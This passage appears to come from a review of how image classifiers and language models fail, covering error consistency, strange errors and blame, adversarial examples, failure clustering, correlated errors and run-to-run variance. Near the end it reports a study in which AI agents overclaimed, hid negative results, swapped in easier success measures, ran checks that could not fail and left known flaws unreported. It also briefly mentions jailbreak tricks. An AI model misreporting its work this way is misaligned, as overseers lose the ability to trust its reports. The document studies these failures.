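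Kappa can be misleading when there are few mistakes. In the example with 100 items, one more or one fewer shared mistake would change kappa by 0.11. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) is about this uncertainty and how it affects comparisons between classifiers.

A difference in accuracy also limits how high kappa can go. If a person is right on 90 items out of 100 and a network is right on 99, kappa can be no higher than about 0.17, even when the network's only mistake is one the person also made. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) describes this trade-off in a widely used comparison of people and networks, where a classifier must be about as accurate as people, and no more accurate, to reach the highest kappa. A low kappa for a very accurate network is therefore weak evidence that its failures are unlike human ones.

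### Do newer networks fail more like people?

The gap has narrowed since 2020, but most comparisons still find one. *LAION-C* (2025), a test for networks trained on pictures from across the web, reports kappa values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and networks, and calls the remaining differences quite large.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted distorted pictures by how much the distortion lowered people's accuracy, so they could compare networks at the same level of human difficulty. For almost all the networks, people's failures matched other people's more closely than they matched the network's. But when a person and a network both got a mildly distorted picture wrong, several networks' answers resembled the person's nearly as much as other people's did. Some distortions apparently lead both to the same wrong answer. The networks that combine vision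 with language, CLIP and BLIP, came closest to people overall, but they are older and simpler than today's chatbots.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested how vision models group the parts of a picture into a whole. It compared each model's right and wrong answers with the share of ten people who got each item right. The correlation was 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, a current chatbot model, but 0.53 for SigLIP, an image network that was more accurate than the people were. How hard people found an item would therefore have predicted Claude's failures well, but SigLIP's much less well. Agreement between pairs of people also varied widely, with kappa ranging from 0.15 to 0.81.

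*Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) likewise found that the models, which accept both pictures and text, missed most of the inconsistencies that a person missed. This is fairly weak evidence that the models fail in the same way people do, because none of them came close to human accuracy, and a model that fails on most items will also fail on most of the few that a person gets wrong.

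Networks and people make different mistakes partly because of the fine detail in pictures. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* reports that blurring the test pictures makes a network's mistakes much more like people's. This result fits the finding that networks rely on patterns people barely use, because blurring removes the faint, fine patterns that many adversarial perturbations exploit.

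### Mistakes of language models

Schneier and Sanders argued in January 2025 that the mistakes of language models lack the warning signs of human ones. Human mistakes cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. A language model, they wrote, might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and would be equally confident either way. The model that rounded 737 school buses up to 738 fits this description, because it made that mistake after getting the harder division right.

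Some of the mistakes networks make resemble human ones. A small change in the wording of a question can completely change a model's answer, but pollsters know that wording affects people's answers too. Some of the tricks that get models to break their rules, such as claiming that a request is only a joke, would also work on a person, but spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of typed symbols would not.

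More recent work supports part of their case. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted people's and language models' wrong answers on reasoning tasks into categories and found that both sets of mistakes were spread similarly across them. Order effects were weaker and less consistent in the models. But people and models can make a similar mix of mistakes and still fail on different questions.

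The mistakes may also be less random than they look. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) asked models several times to list the objects in the same image and measured how consistently they repeated their answers, on a scale where 1 means always. For objects that weren't there, the scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.93, so a model that invented an object once tended to invent it again. A person might be unable to predict such a mistake even though the model would often repeat it on the same image.

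One remedy that Schneier and Sanders suggest is to ask a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different words and combine the answers, which no human expert would tolerate. Repeating the question in the same words will not remove a mistake that the model makes nearly every time, though rewording it might help more. Schneier and Sanders also expect some benefit from making models check their own work. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, models that reviewed their own lists of what was on a computer screen confirmed true and false entries at nearly the same rate, so the review brought no net gain. On another set of images, it did help two of the three models.

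### Strange errors and blame

The philosophers Rathkopf and Heinrichs use a narrower concept, the strange error, for the failures that worry people most. An error is strange if it results from something in the input that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant, and if the answer would strike people who knew the truth as radically wrong. As HLRS puts the second condition, a person who made such an error would invite questions about their sanity. Strange errors can happen without anyone causing them on purpose, and researchers have collected ordinary, unaltered photographs that networks get radically wrong.

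Rathkopf and Heinrichs think that strange errors can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. People are normally to blame for harm only if they knew it might happen or neglected to find out. An elephant and a hippopotamus seem similar to us, so we can guess that someone might confuse them. A network may arrange its classes quite differently, and because the cause of a strange error is hard to notice, we can't tell which inputs will produce one. They argue that without a theory of artefacts like the one Buckner asks for, nobody could be expected to foresee the particular error. They conclude that patients harmed by medical AI should receive compensation even when nobody can identify a culprit.

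They still hold developers to blame for ordinary errors that proper testing would have revealed. They also say that anyone who knows strange errors occur has to take them into account, for example by warning patients about them.

This last exception may cover more cases than they suggest. A builder can't predict which storm will hit a roof, but is still to blame if the roof was too weak for storms. A carmaker can't know which stickers someone will put on which sign, but researchers showed in 2017 that stickers can make a classifier misread a stop sign. A carmaker that ignored this could hardly call the resulting crash unforeseeable. The argument that an error was unforeseeable works better when nobody has seen that kind of error before. The case for compensation holds either way, since an injured patient would find it very hard to prove what a developer should have known.

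### Are fewer but stranger failures worse?

Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist who is right about 950 patients in 1,000 and a medical AI that is right about 990. The two disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the AI's better record does not settle which to believe. They borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a man called Roger identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. After such a mistake, we would doubt that Roger knew what he was doing even when he was right.

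If all mistakes do equal harm, if nobody checks the answers, and if future patients are like past ones, then the doubt about Roger shouldn't change our choice, because ten mistakes are better than fifty, however odd the ten are. Oddness can matter when one of these conditions doesn't hold.

More of an AI's mistakes than an oncologist's can reach patients, even if the AI makes fewer, because its mistakes can be harder to catch. Suppose the oncologist makes 50 mistakes and the AI makes ten. Colleagues know which cases doctors find difficult and catch 45 of the oncologist's mistakes, but they don't know where to look for the AI's and catch only two. The oncologist's patients then suffer five mistakes, and the AI's patients suffer eight.

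These numbers are invented, and the comparison could also favour the AI if people check its answers. A radically wrong answer is hard to predict, but anyone who sees it next to the picture can easily tell it's wrong. Checking helps with photographs of pandas, but less so when the correct answer isn't visible in the scan or when a car has to act before anyone can look.

When a person and a network both examine every case, it is an advantage that they fail on different ones. If two observers each get 10 of 100 cases wrong, they are both wrong on four cases when kappa is 0.33, but on only one when kappa is 0. Another person can then decide the cases on which they disagree. A supervisor who checks only the cases that look difficult does not get this benefit.

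The strangeness of a mistake does not determine how much harm it does. A tired driver might mistake a stop sign for a yield sign, and that error could kill someone. A car that mistook the stop sign for a hippopotamus would be making a stranger error, but it would probably brake. Humphreys has suggested accepting only networks whose answers are never too far from the truth, as measured by what people consider similar. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no amount of testing could prove this for every possible input, and that the rule might exclude a more accurate network in favour of a less accurate one. The rule would also reject a network that made the hippopotamus error and might accept one that made the yield sign error, so a limit on harm would make more sense.

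Strange errors matter most when conditions change. We have a fair idea of how a good doctor will perform in another hospital because we know roughly how people see and reason. A strange error suggests that the network relies on something people don't use, which may not be present in the new hospital. Xu and colleagues found that networks' accuracy varied more across types of distortion than people's did. The oncologist's error rate of 50 in 1,000 may therefore be a better guide to performance elsewhere than the AI's 10 in 1,000, and the new hospital would need to test the AI on its own patients before relying on the lower figure.

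## Are failures rare and scattered?

Before relying on the AI's error rate of ten mistakes in 1,000, the new hospital would want to know which patients those mistakes affected. They might be spread over all kinds of patients, or most of them might fall on one kind, such as people with metal implants. The error rate would be the same in both cases, but people who quote one usually assume that the failures are scattered. They also tend to assume that failures are rare, meaning that if a network gets one input right, it will almost certainly get a very similar input right too.

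### Pockets of wrong answers

Early explanations of adversarial examples treated them as improbable. According to *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021), Papernot and colleagues suggested that these inputs fool networks because they lie in regions where ordinary data rarely fall. If such regions are small pockets of wrong answers among mostly right ones, an attacker who searches for one will find it, but a camera will hardly ever produce a picture that falls into one by chance.

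Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that a less surprising weakness can explain why adversarial examples exist. Networks also misread pictures covered in random noise, like the grain in a photograph taken in the dark. From how often a network fails on noisy copies of a photograph, they estimated how close the nearest failure should be to the original.

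### From random noise to the nearest error

A photograph made of $n$ numbers is a point in a space with $n$ dimensions. The network's decision boundary separates the points it labels correctly from those it gets wrong. Suppose that this boundary is flat and lies at a distance $d$ from the photograph. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the photograph across it. That part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many numbers the photograph has. The error rate on noisy copies, $\mu$, is the chance that this part is larger than $d$:

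$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses the calculation. For an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ the boundary is 0.23 away.

The noise is much larger than this because it changes every number in the picture. Its Euclidean size is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the typical size is 39. Thus 99 out of 100 random changes of size 39 cause no error, but a change of size 0.23 in the right direction does. Spread evenly over the picture, the smaller change would alter each number by about 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than a sixth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

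The boundary moves surprisingly little when errors in noise become much rarer. If the network misclassified only one noisy copy in a million, the boundary would be 0.48 away, about twice as far as before. A tester could therefore add random noise to a photograph thousands of times without seeing an error, even though an error lies very close to the photograph.

### Real boundaries

A real network's decision boundary is not flat, so Ford and colleagues measured how well the formula works. For each test photograph, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, the standard attack, which can miss closer errors. In several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to the error they found was close to the flat-boundary prediction for most photographs.

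One example is another photograph of a panda. With noise of $\sigma = 0.08$, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But when any wrong label counted, the attack found an error at only 0.024, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. The formula estimated the distance to the nearest "poodle" error reasonably well, but greatly overestimated the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

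The formula can also underestimate how far away errors are, and it did so most for adversarially trained networks. One such network for handwritten digits resisted small perturbations but did no better in noise, so networks that are robust to small perturbations aren't always more robust to noise.

If a network gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of all the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary between right and wrong answers. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A flat boundary keeps errors as far from the typical noisy copy as any shape can. The guarantee doesn't cover the original photograph, which could be farther from any error.

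Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through the space of pictures, each containing a clean photograph, an error found with random noise and an error found with an adversarial attack. In the slices for the panda and for a CIFAR-10 photograph, both errors lay in the same connected region, which had a nearly straight edge. The adversarial example was a point in that region close to the photograph. Random noise mostly misses such a region because nearly all directions in a space with so many dimensions run almost parallel to its edge.

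On this account, the errors fill large regions that begin very close to ordinary photographs, rather than tiny pockets. Their location doesn't tell us whether they are caused by a quirk of one network or a pattern in the data.

### Ordinary photographs that networks misread

Networks also fail on photographs that nobody has altered. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 such photographs in a test set called ImageNet-A. They chose 200 ImageNet classes different enough that a typical mistake would be more like calling a Persian cat a candle than confusing two breeds of terrier. They then downloaded pictures from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and deleted a picture if either of two ResNet-50 networks labelled it correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

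For dragonflies, this filter reduced 81,413 pictures to 8,925. The researchers then limited how often any one confusion could appear, which left 1,452, and picked 80 clear pictures by hand. The share of pictures that passed the filter, 11%, is not the networks' failure rate on dragonfly photographs. Some of the 8,925 probably had a wrong label or showed several things at once. The filter also removed some pictures that a network would normally misread, because it tested ten crops of each picture and deleted the picture if a network got any of them right.

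ResNet-50's low accuracy on this test set follows from how the researchers chose the pictures, but other networks failed on them too. DenseNet-121, which had no part in the selection, got about 2% right, while ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on standard ImageNet pictures of the same classes. The researchers estimated that people who knew the classes got about 90% of the new pictures right. The best result they list for a vision transformer, a later type of network, is 28.2%. These scores date from 2021 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how current networks would do, but they show that many networks of that time could fail on clear, unaltered photographs.

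Many of the failures followed recognisable patterns. Networks tended to associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and dumpsters with garbage trucks. Some confusions, such as that between Persian cats and lynxes, were so heavily overrepresented that the researchers had to limit how often they appeared in ImageNet-A. The dataset is therefore more varied than the failures it came from.

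### Tiny perturbations or ordinary changes?

Since failures also occur without an attacker, some researchers think the field has paid too much attention to tiny perturbations and too little to ordinary distribution shift. Ford and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a defence against adversarial examples also report how it performs on images with noise, blur, fog and similar changes.

In one of their experiments, an ImageNet classifier trained on noisy pictures labelled 57% of very noisy test pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 10% when the same pictures were saved in the common JPEG format. The network labelled one picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% confidence afterwards. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions, and nobody had designed the compression to fool a network.

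Resistance to small perturbations does not guarantee resistance to ordinary changes. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, an adversarially trained network got about 55% right, compared with about 85% for an ordinary one. Adversarial training helped with noise and blur. But on ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network got 1.68% right, slightly less than the 2.17% of an ordinary ResNet-50.

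Testing in noise is also practical. Finding the exact nearest error to a photograph is computationally very hard, but adding noise to a test set and counting the mistakes is easy. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that had turned out not to work. None had improved accuracy in noise, so this test would have raised doubts about them at once.

The argument is strongest for systems that nobody has much reason to attack. A road-sign classifier will encounter fog, snow and compressed images, and how much each matters depends on how often it occurs. The worst case matters more for a fraud filter, because attackers will look for it. Searching for the worst case can also reveal weaknesses that random testing would almost never find, as the calculation for a flat boundary shows.

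### Blocks, strips and points

Software testers describe a program's failures by their rate and their pattern. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defines the failure rate as the proportion of all possible inputs that cause failure. The failure pattern is where those inputs lie and what shapes they form. Testers commonly distinguish block, strip and point patterns.

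A program that calculates postage from a parcel's weight and travel distance could fail in different patterns. If it overcharges for parcels between 5 and 6 kilograms that travel between 300 and 400 kilometres, the failures form a block. If it overcharges for every parcel between 5 and 5.1 kilograms, whatever the distance, they form a strip. If it goes wrong only for a few unconnected combinations of weight and distance, they form points. All three versions could have the same failure rate.

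Earlier studies cited by Huang and colleagues found that failing inputs form blocks and strips more often than isolated points. In most programs, then, an input is likely to have the same outcome, pass or fail, as the inputs close to it. Adaptive random testing uses this to find failures with fewer tests. The tester generates several random candidates, measures how far each is from the nearest input that has already passed, and runs the one with the greatest distance. For example, if the program has handled parcels of 2 and 9 kilograms correctly and the candidates weigh 3 and 6 kilograms, the tester runs the one that weighs 6.

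In ordinary software, failures cluster partly because a single faulty line of code can affect a whole range of inputs. A network has no such lines, so researchers have to look for failure regions by examining the failures themselves.

### Do a network's failures cluster?

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) grouped the pictures that a network misread. They described each picture by 512 numbers from VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, along with its correct class and the class the tested network gave it. They then used a clustering program to find dense groups. For a 12-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the program found 187 groups containing all but 56 of the 1,707 misread test pictures.

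A clustering program will find groups in most collections of pictures, so the researchers checked whether the members of a group failed for the same reason. They added 85% of the misread pictures in one group to the training data with correct labels, retrained the network, and tested it on the remaining 15% and on all the other groups. They did this five times for each of the ten largest groups from each of two networks. Before retraining, accuracy on all these pictures was zero because the groups contained only mistakes.

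| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same group | Average accuracy on the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

Retraining with extra pictures from one group helped with that group much more than with the others, which suggests that the pictures in it had something in common. The gain on other groups may partly come from retraining itself. A newly trained network makes somewhat different mistakes, so even without extra pictures it will get some pictures right that the old network got wrong.

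The experiment supports the idea that failures come in related groups, but it doesn't show that each group has a single cause. The clustering program was given both the correct class and the network's wrong answer, so a group might have only those labels in common, such as deer that the network labeled as horses. Training on more deer images of this kind would make the network more likely to answer "deer", even if the mistakes had several different causes.

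In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), Singla, Nushi and colleagues looked for visible attributes that accompany failure. They took these attributes from an adversarially trained network, whose features are easier for people to recognise. For each class, they selected the 20 features that were most informative about whether the tested network would fail. They then trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about these features, to separate failures from successes.

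A ResNet-50 network misclassified 30.9% of ImageNet's training pictures of purses. One feature seemed to respond to buckles, and the error rate was 41.8% on pictures where it was weak. These pictures accounted for 64.1% of all the failures on purses. We can calculate from these figures that they made up about 47% of the purse pictures and that the error rate on the rest was about 21%, so a purse without a visible buckle was about twice as likely to be misclassified. Each class has about 1,300 training pictures, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the missing buckle may not be the cause, since purses without buckles could differ from the others in other ways.

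De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2026), in *TOPOMAP*, grouped inputs without using the tested network. Their program reduces each input to a smaller set of numbers and arranges similar inputs into groups on a map. It tries many ways of doing this and keeps the map whose groups another network can most easily tell apart. They applied it to six datasets, including handwritten digits, speech, news articles and pictures of roads.

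To test whether failures were concentrated in particular groups of inputs, researchers deliberately damaged the training of networks, for example by changing some of the labels. They marked the test inputs that the damaged networks got wrong more often than the undamaged ones. Starting with the group with the highest share of marked inputs, they added groups until they had enough inputs to reveal the damage. On average, this took about 9% of the test data, while a random selection of the same size revealed the damage only 65% of the time.

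Failures clustered more strongly for handwritten digits than for CIFAR-10. For digits, 25.2% of the inputs in the selected groups were marked, compared with 8.5% in a random selection. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 57.0% and 47.7%. Since the researchers selected the groups with the most marked inputs, some gap would appear even if failures were scattered at random. The result for digits is still fairly convincing, but the one for CIFAR-10 is weak evidence. The failures also came from damaged networks, and a carefully trained network's failures might be distributed differently.

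### What counts as a neighbour?

A failure region is a group of neighbouring inputs that all cause failure, so finding one requires a way to measure the distance between inputs. This distance is easy to define for the weights of parcels but much less obvious for photographs.

The Euclidean distance between the pixel values of two pictures often doesn't match human judgement of how similar they are. Adding 0.1 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph makes it slightly brighter and moves it a distance of 5.5. Changing a black square of three by three pixels to white moves it only 5.2. Most people would call the brighter photograph the same picture, while the white square might cover the only visible part of a bird's head. Whether failures form one region or are scattered may therefore depend on how distance is measured.

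This is why researchers often measure distance with the features of a trained network, but that network's training then influences which pictures count as similar. VGG-16 was trained to tell ImageNet classes apart, and its features may not capture differences that don't help with this. If another network fails because of a faint texture that VGG-16's features don't capture, its failures could look scattered even though they have a common cause. Conversely, a network could fail for different reasons on pictures that have similar VGG-16 features. Singla and colleagues likewise point out that the features they extract describe the pictures, and that the tested network may not use them.

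De Vita and colleagues found that different ways of reducing and grouping the same inputs could produce very different maps. They also asked people to sort pictures into the groups their program had made. For digits, the groups that people found easier to separate tended to be the ones a network separated easily, with a correlation of 0.74. For CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.35, too weak to rule out chance. Some of those groups may depend on features that people don't notice, which would make it hard to tell a driver or doctor when to be careful.

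Retraining gives some protection against this problem. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used VGG-16 to form their groups, but they judged each group by whether retraining the tested network on some of its pictures also corrected mistakes on the others. If VGG-16's groups had been unrelated to the network's mistakes, retraining on pictures from one group should have helped all groups about equally.

### What an average can hide

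When failures cluster, the average error rate may be accurate for hardly any of the situations in which people use the network. Suppose a sign classifier misreads 100 of 10,000 test signs, an error rate of 1%. Snow partly covers 200 of the signs, and the classifier misreads 60 of these, or 30%. It misreads only 40 of the other 9,800, or about 0.4%.

| Signs | Number tested | Misread | Error rate |
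|---|---|---|---|
| Partly covered by snow | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All others | 9,800 | 40 | 0.4% |
| All signs | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The average error rate overstates the risk on a clear day, but in snow the error rate is 30 times the average. A small test could easily miss this. A random sample of 100 signs would contain two snowy ones on average, and about 13% of such samples would contain none.

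Failures can also be concentrated in particular groups of people. Singla and colleagues cite earlier work which found that several commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph made significantly more mistakes on women with darker skin. A user would not have known this from the programs' overall accuracy.

Developers can address clustered failures once they know where they occur. For example, they could add photographs of snowy signs to the training data, or make the car slow down when it snows. If the 100 failures were scattered over all kinds of signs, no single measure of this kind would remove most of them.

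But developers who search for bad groups will also find some that exist only by chance. Suppose the failures are scattered and the classifier misreads 1% of every kind of sign. If the developers divide 1,000 signs into 100 groups of ten, about ten groups will contain at least one failure and so appear to have an error rate of 10% or more. They should therefore test any suspicious group again on new photographs. If the classifier misreads about 30 of 100 new snowy signs, snow is a real weakness, whereas one or two mistakes would suggest the first result was chance.

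## Do failures strike independently of one another?

Snow on a sign is a problem for every camera that looks at it. Suppose a carmaker adds a second, separately trained sign classifier as a backup, and it too misreads 30% of the 200 snowy signs and about 0.4% of the other 9,800. Each classifier then gets about 100 of the 10,000 signs wrong, or about 1%. If their failures were independent, both would misread about 1% of 1% of the signs, which is one sign. But even if the two networks have nothing else in common, both will misread 30% of 30% of the snowy signs, or 9%, which is 18 signs.

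People multiply failure rates like this for backup systems. They also do it when they ask one model the same question several times, or when they estimate the chance that an AI system will complete a long task without a mistake. All three calculations can be wrong because some inputs are harder than others.

### Two systems and one hard input

Let $\theta$ be the difficulty of an input, defined as the chance that a newly developed system fails on it. Two systems developed separately then both fail on that input with probability $\theta^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

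$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

where $E$ is the average over inputs and $\mathrm{Var}$ the variance. Eckhardt and Lee derived this result for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. A variance can't be negative, so systems developed in this way fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They fail together exactly that often only if every input is equally difficult.

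If two models each fail on 5% of inputs and their failures are independent, both will fail on 0.25% of inputs. If one instead fails on 60% of the inputs the other fails on, both will fail on 3%, which is twelve times as many. This would happen, for example, if one input in twelve were hard and each model failed independently on 60% of the hard inputs and never on the rest.

Adding a third such model and taking a majority vote doesn't help here. If the question has only two possible answers, models that are wrong always agree. With independent failures, the vote would be wrong on about 0.7% of inputs. But when one input in twelve is hard, at least two of the three models fail on 65% of the hard inputs, so the vote is wrong on 5.4% of all inputs, slightly more than a single model. This happens because each model is wrong more often than right on the hard inputs, which makes the majority even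 more likely to be wrong on them.

The backup works better if the inputs that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for the main system. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the probabilities that two kinds of system fail on a given input, the two systems fail together with probability $E[\theta_A]E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$, and the covariance can be zero or negative. For example, snow doesn't affect a map of known stop signs. The map is most likely to be wrong about a new sign, which a camera can probably read well because the sign is clean.

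Two image networks trained on the same photographs may fail together more often than the formula for separately developed systems predicts. Besides having trouble with the same inputs, they can learn the same accidental patterns from those photographs. Adversarial examples made for one often fool the other too.

### Language models that share mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measure how similar language models' errors are. The second paper considers only the questions that two models both get wrong, and counts how often they choose the same answer. If the models picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time.

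The errors were correlated, and substantially more so for models that were accurate, came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. A company that buys two of the best models to check each other may therefore get less protection than it expects. When one model grades another's answers, it may accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. If several employers screen applications with similar models, they may all wrongly reject the same applicant.

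Part of the correlation may come from the questions. Some wrong answers are nearly right, and accurate models may prefer them for that reason, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges. Faulty answer keys could have a similar effect. If the key is wrong and two good models both give the right answer, they are recorded as making the same error. Accurate models make few real errors, so such cases would be a larger share of their recorded errors.

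The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which the formula above describes. When two of three models are wrong, a majority vote can still avoid returning a wrong answer if their answers differ, because neither answer has a majority. People need both numbers to know how much a vote will help.

Longer tasks offer more to compare than a single answer. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents, each built on a different model, the same 100 research tasks based on published papers. They had another AI agent read all 800 records and sort the failures into 45 patterns. On 50 records that human experts had also labelled, its labels agreed well with theirs (kappa = 0.75).

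Four patterns were among the ten most common for every model: the agents claimed more than they had found and hid negative results, drew conclusions that their method didn't support, replaced the required measure of success with an easier one, and ran checks that could not fail. In the most common pattern, which appeared in 82.5% of the runs, the agent found a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. Fei and colleagues are less confident about labels of this kind because they require more judgement.

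These results show that the agents fail in similar ways, but not whether they fail on the same tasks. If two agents each left a known flaw uncorrected 82.5% of the time and their failures were independent, both would still do so on 68% of tasks. Their shared habits still make it risky to have one agent review another's report. The models differed much more in how often they invented results, from 3 runs in 100 for two of them to 36 in 100 for another, so a second model might be more useful for catching invented results.

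### The same model, run again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of their runs. One has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the other always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails the rest. An ordinary test runs each task only once, so it can't distinguish them.

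| | Random failures | Fixed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks passed eight times running | 43% | 90% |
| Tasks passed at least once in eight runs | almost 100% | 90% |
| Tasks that a majority of three runs get right | 97% | 90% |

Random failures are worse than fixed ones for a company that wants every customer with the same request to get the same result, but better for a programmer who can rerun the agent and recognise a good answer. Rerunning the agent doesn't get rid of fixed failures, but developers can find the tasks where they occur and keep the agent away from them.

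Statisticians describe this difference by splitting error into bias and variance. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and let $p$ be the chance of success on one task. Then

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

The bias is the distance between a perfect score and the agent's average score, and the variance is the spread of single runs around that average. An agent that fails every time has only bias. For the agent with a 90% chance of success on every task, bias contributes 0.01 of the 0.10 error and variance contributes 0.09, so 90% of its error is random.

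Real agents are somewhere between the two in the table. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks, most of which the models attempted several times. Nguyen and Fithian call the standard analysis's assumption that runs are independent once the length of the task is known "certainly wrong". Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites their finding that in 83% of cases a model passed all its runs of a task or failed them all, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. The cause is again varying difficulty. Two tasks that take a person an hour can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model, so a model that fails one run of a task is more likely to fail the next.

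### How much of the error is random?

The 83% includes tasks that a model always passed, so it doesn't measure how much of the error was random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Hot Mess of AI* for several language models on science questions, general knowledge and software problems, among other tests. They collected at least 30 answers to each question from each model. For the software problems, they applied the squared-error formula above to each automatic test that the code had to pass. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related measure based on the probabilities the model gave to the options.

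The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Models reason longer about hard questions, so Hägele and colleagues controlled for difficulty by splitting the answers to each question at their median length. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer answers, although both halves were about equally accurate.

Larger models did not necessarily fail more predictably. In the Qwen3 family, error fell with size on all kinds of question. The share of the error that was random also fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. Where it rose, consistent mistakes had fallen faster with size than random ones.

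Averaging several answers reduces random error (variance) but not fixed error (bias). Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each science question from the model o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias did not change. Averaging is of little use to an agent that acts in the world, because it can't average actions such as sending an email.

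Hägele and colleagues infer that the failures of very capable systems on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their tests had clear right answers, and they expect bias to dominate where developers have trained a system towards the wrong objective. The tests can also overstate bias, because a model will fail a faulty automatic test every time. The commercial models named in the study, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, date from 2025, so the proportions may differ for today's models.

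### Do better agents give steadier results?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested newer models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each of 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but 24 were left out because earlier work had found errors in them. They measured consistency by scoring each task $1 - 4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of successful runs and $p(1-p)$ is again the variance, and averaging the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it. If an agent should always approve a refund but does so in three runs out of five, the task scores 0.04.

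Consistency was low to modest for all the models, and newer ones did not reliably improve on both tests. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and therefore vary more from run to run. Another explanation for some small models is that an agent too weak to solve a task at all fails it every time and so receives a perfect consistency score.

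The measure also depends partly on accuracy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs will score at least 0.64 no matter how its failures are distributed across tasks, while one that succeeds on half can score anything from 0 to 1. With only five runs per task, chance also raises the score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would score about 0.2 on average, because successes and failures don't split evenly over five runs. Comparing two agents' scores is therefore most informative when their accuracy is similar.

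Rabanser and colleagues turned off random word choice where the models allowed it. The remaining variation came from causes such as tiny rounding differences when a server handles many requests at once. They point out that agents may be less consistent with random word choice left on, a setting that is sometimes necessary for the best accuracy. They tested only one set of tools and instructions for each benchmark, and another set might have given different results.

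### A half-life for long tasks

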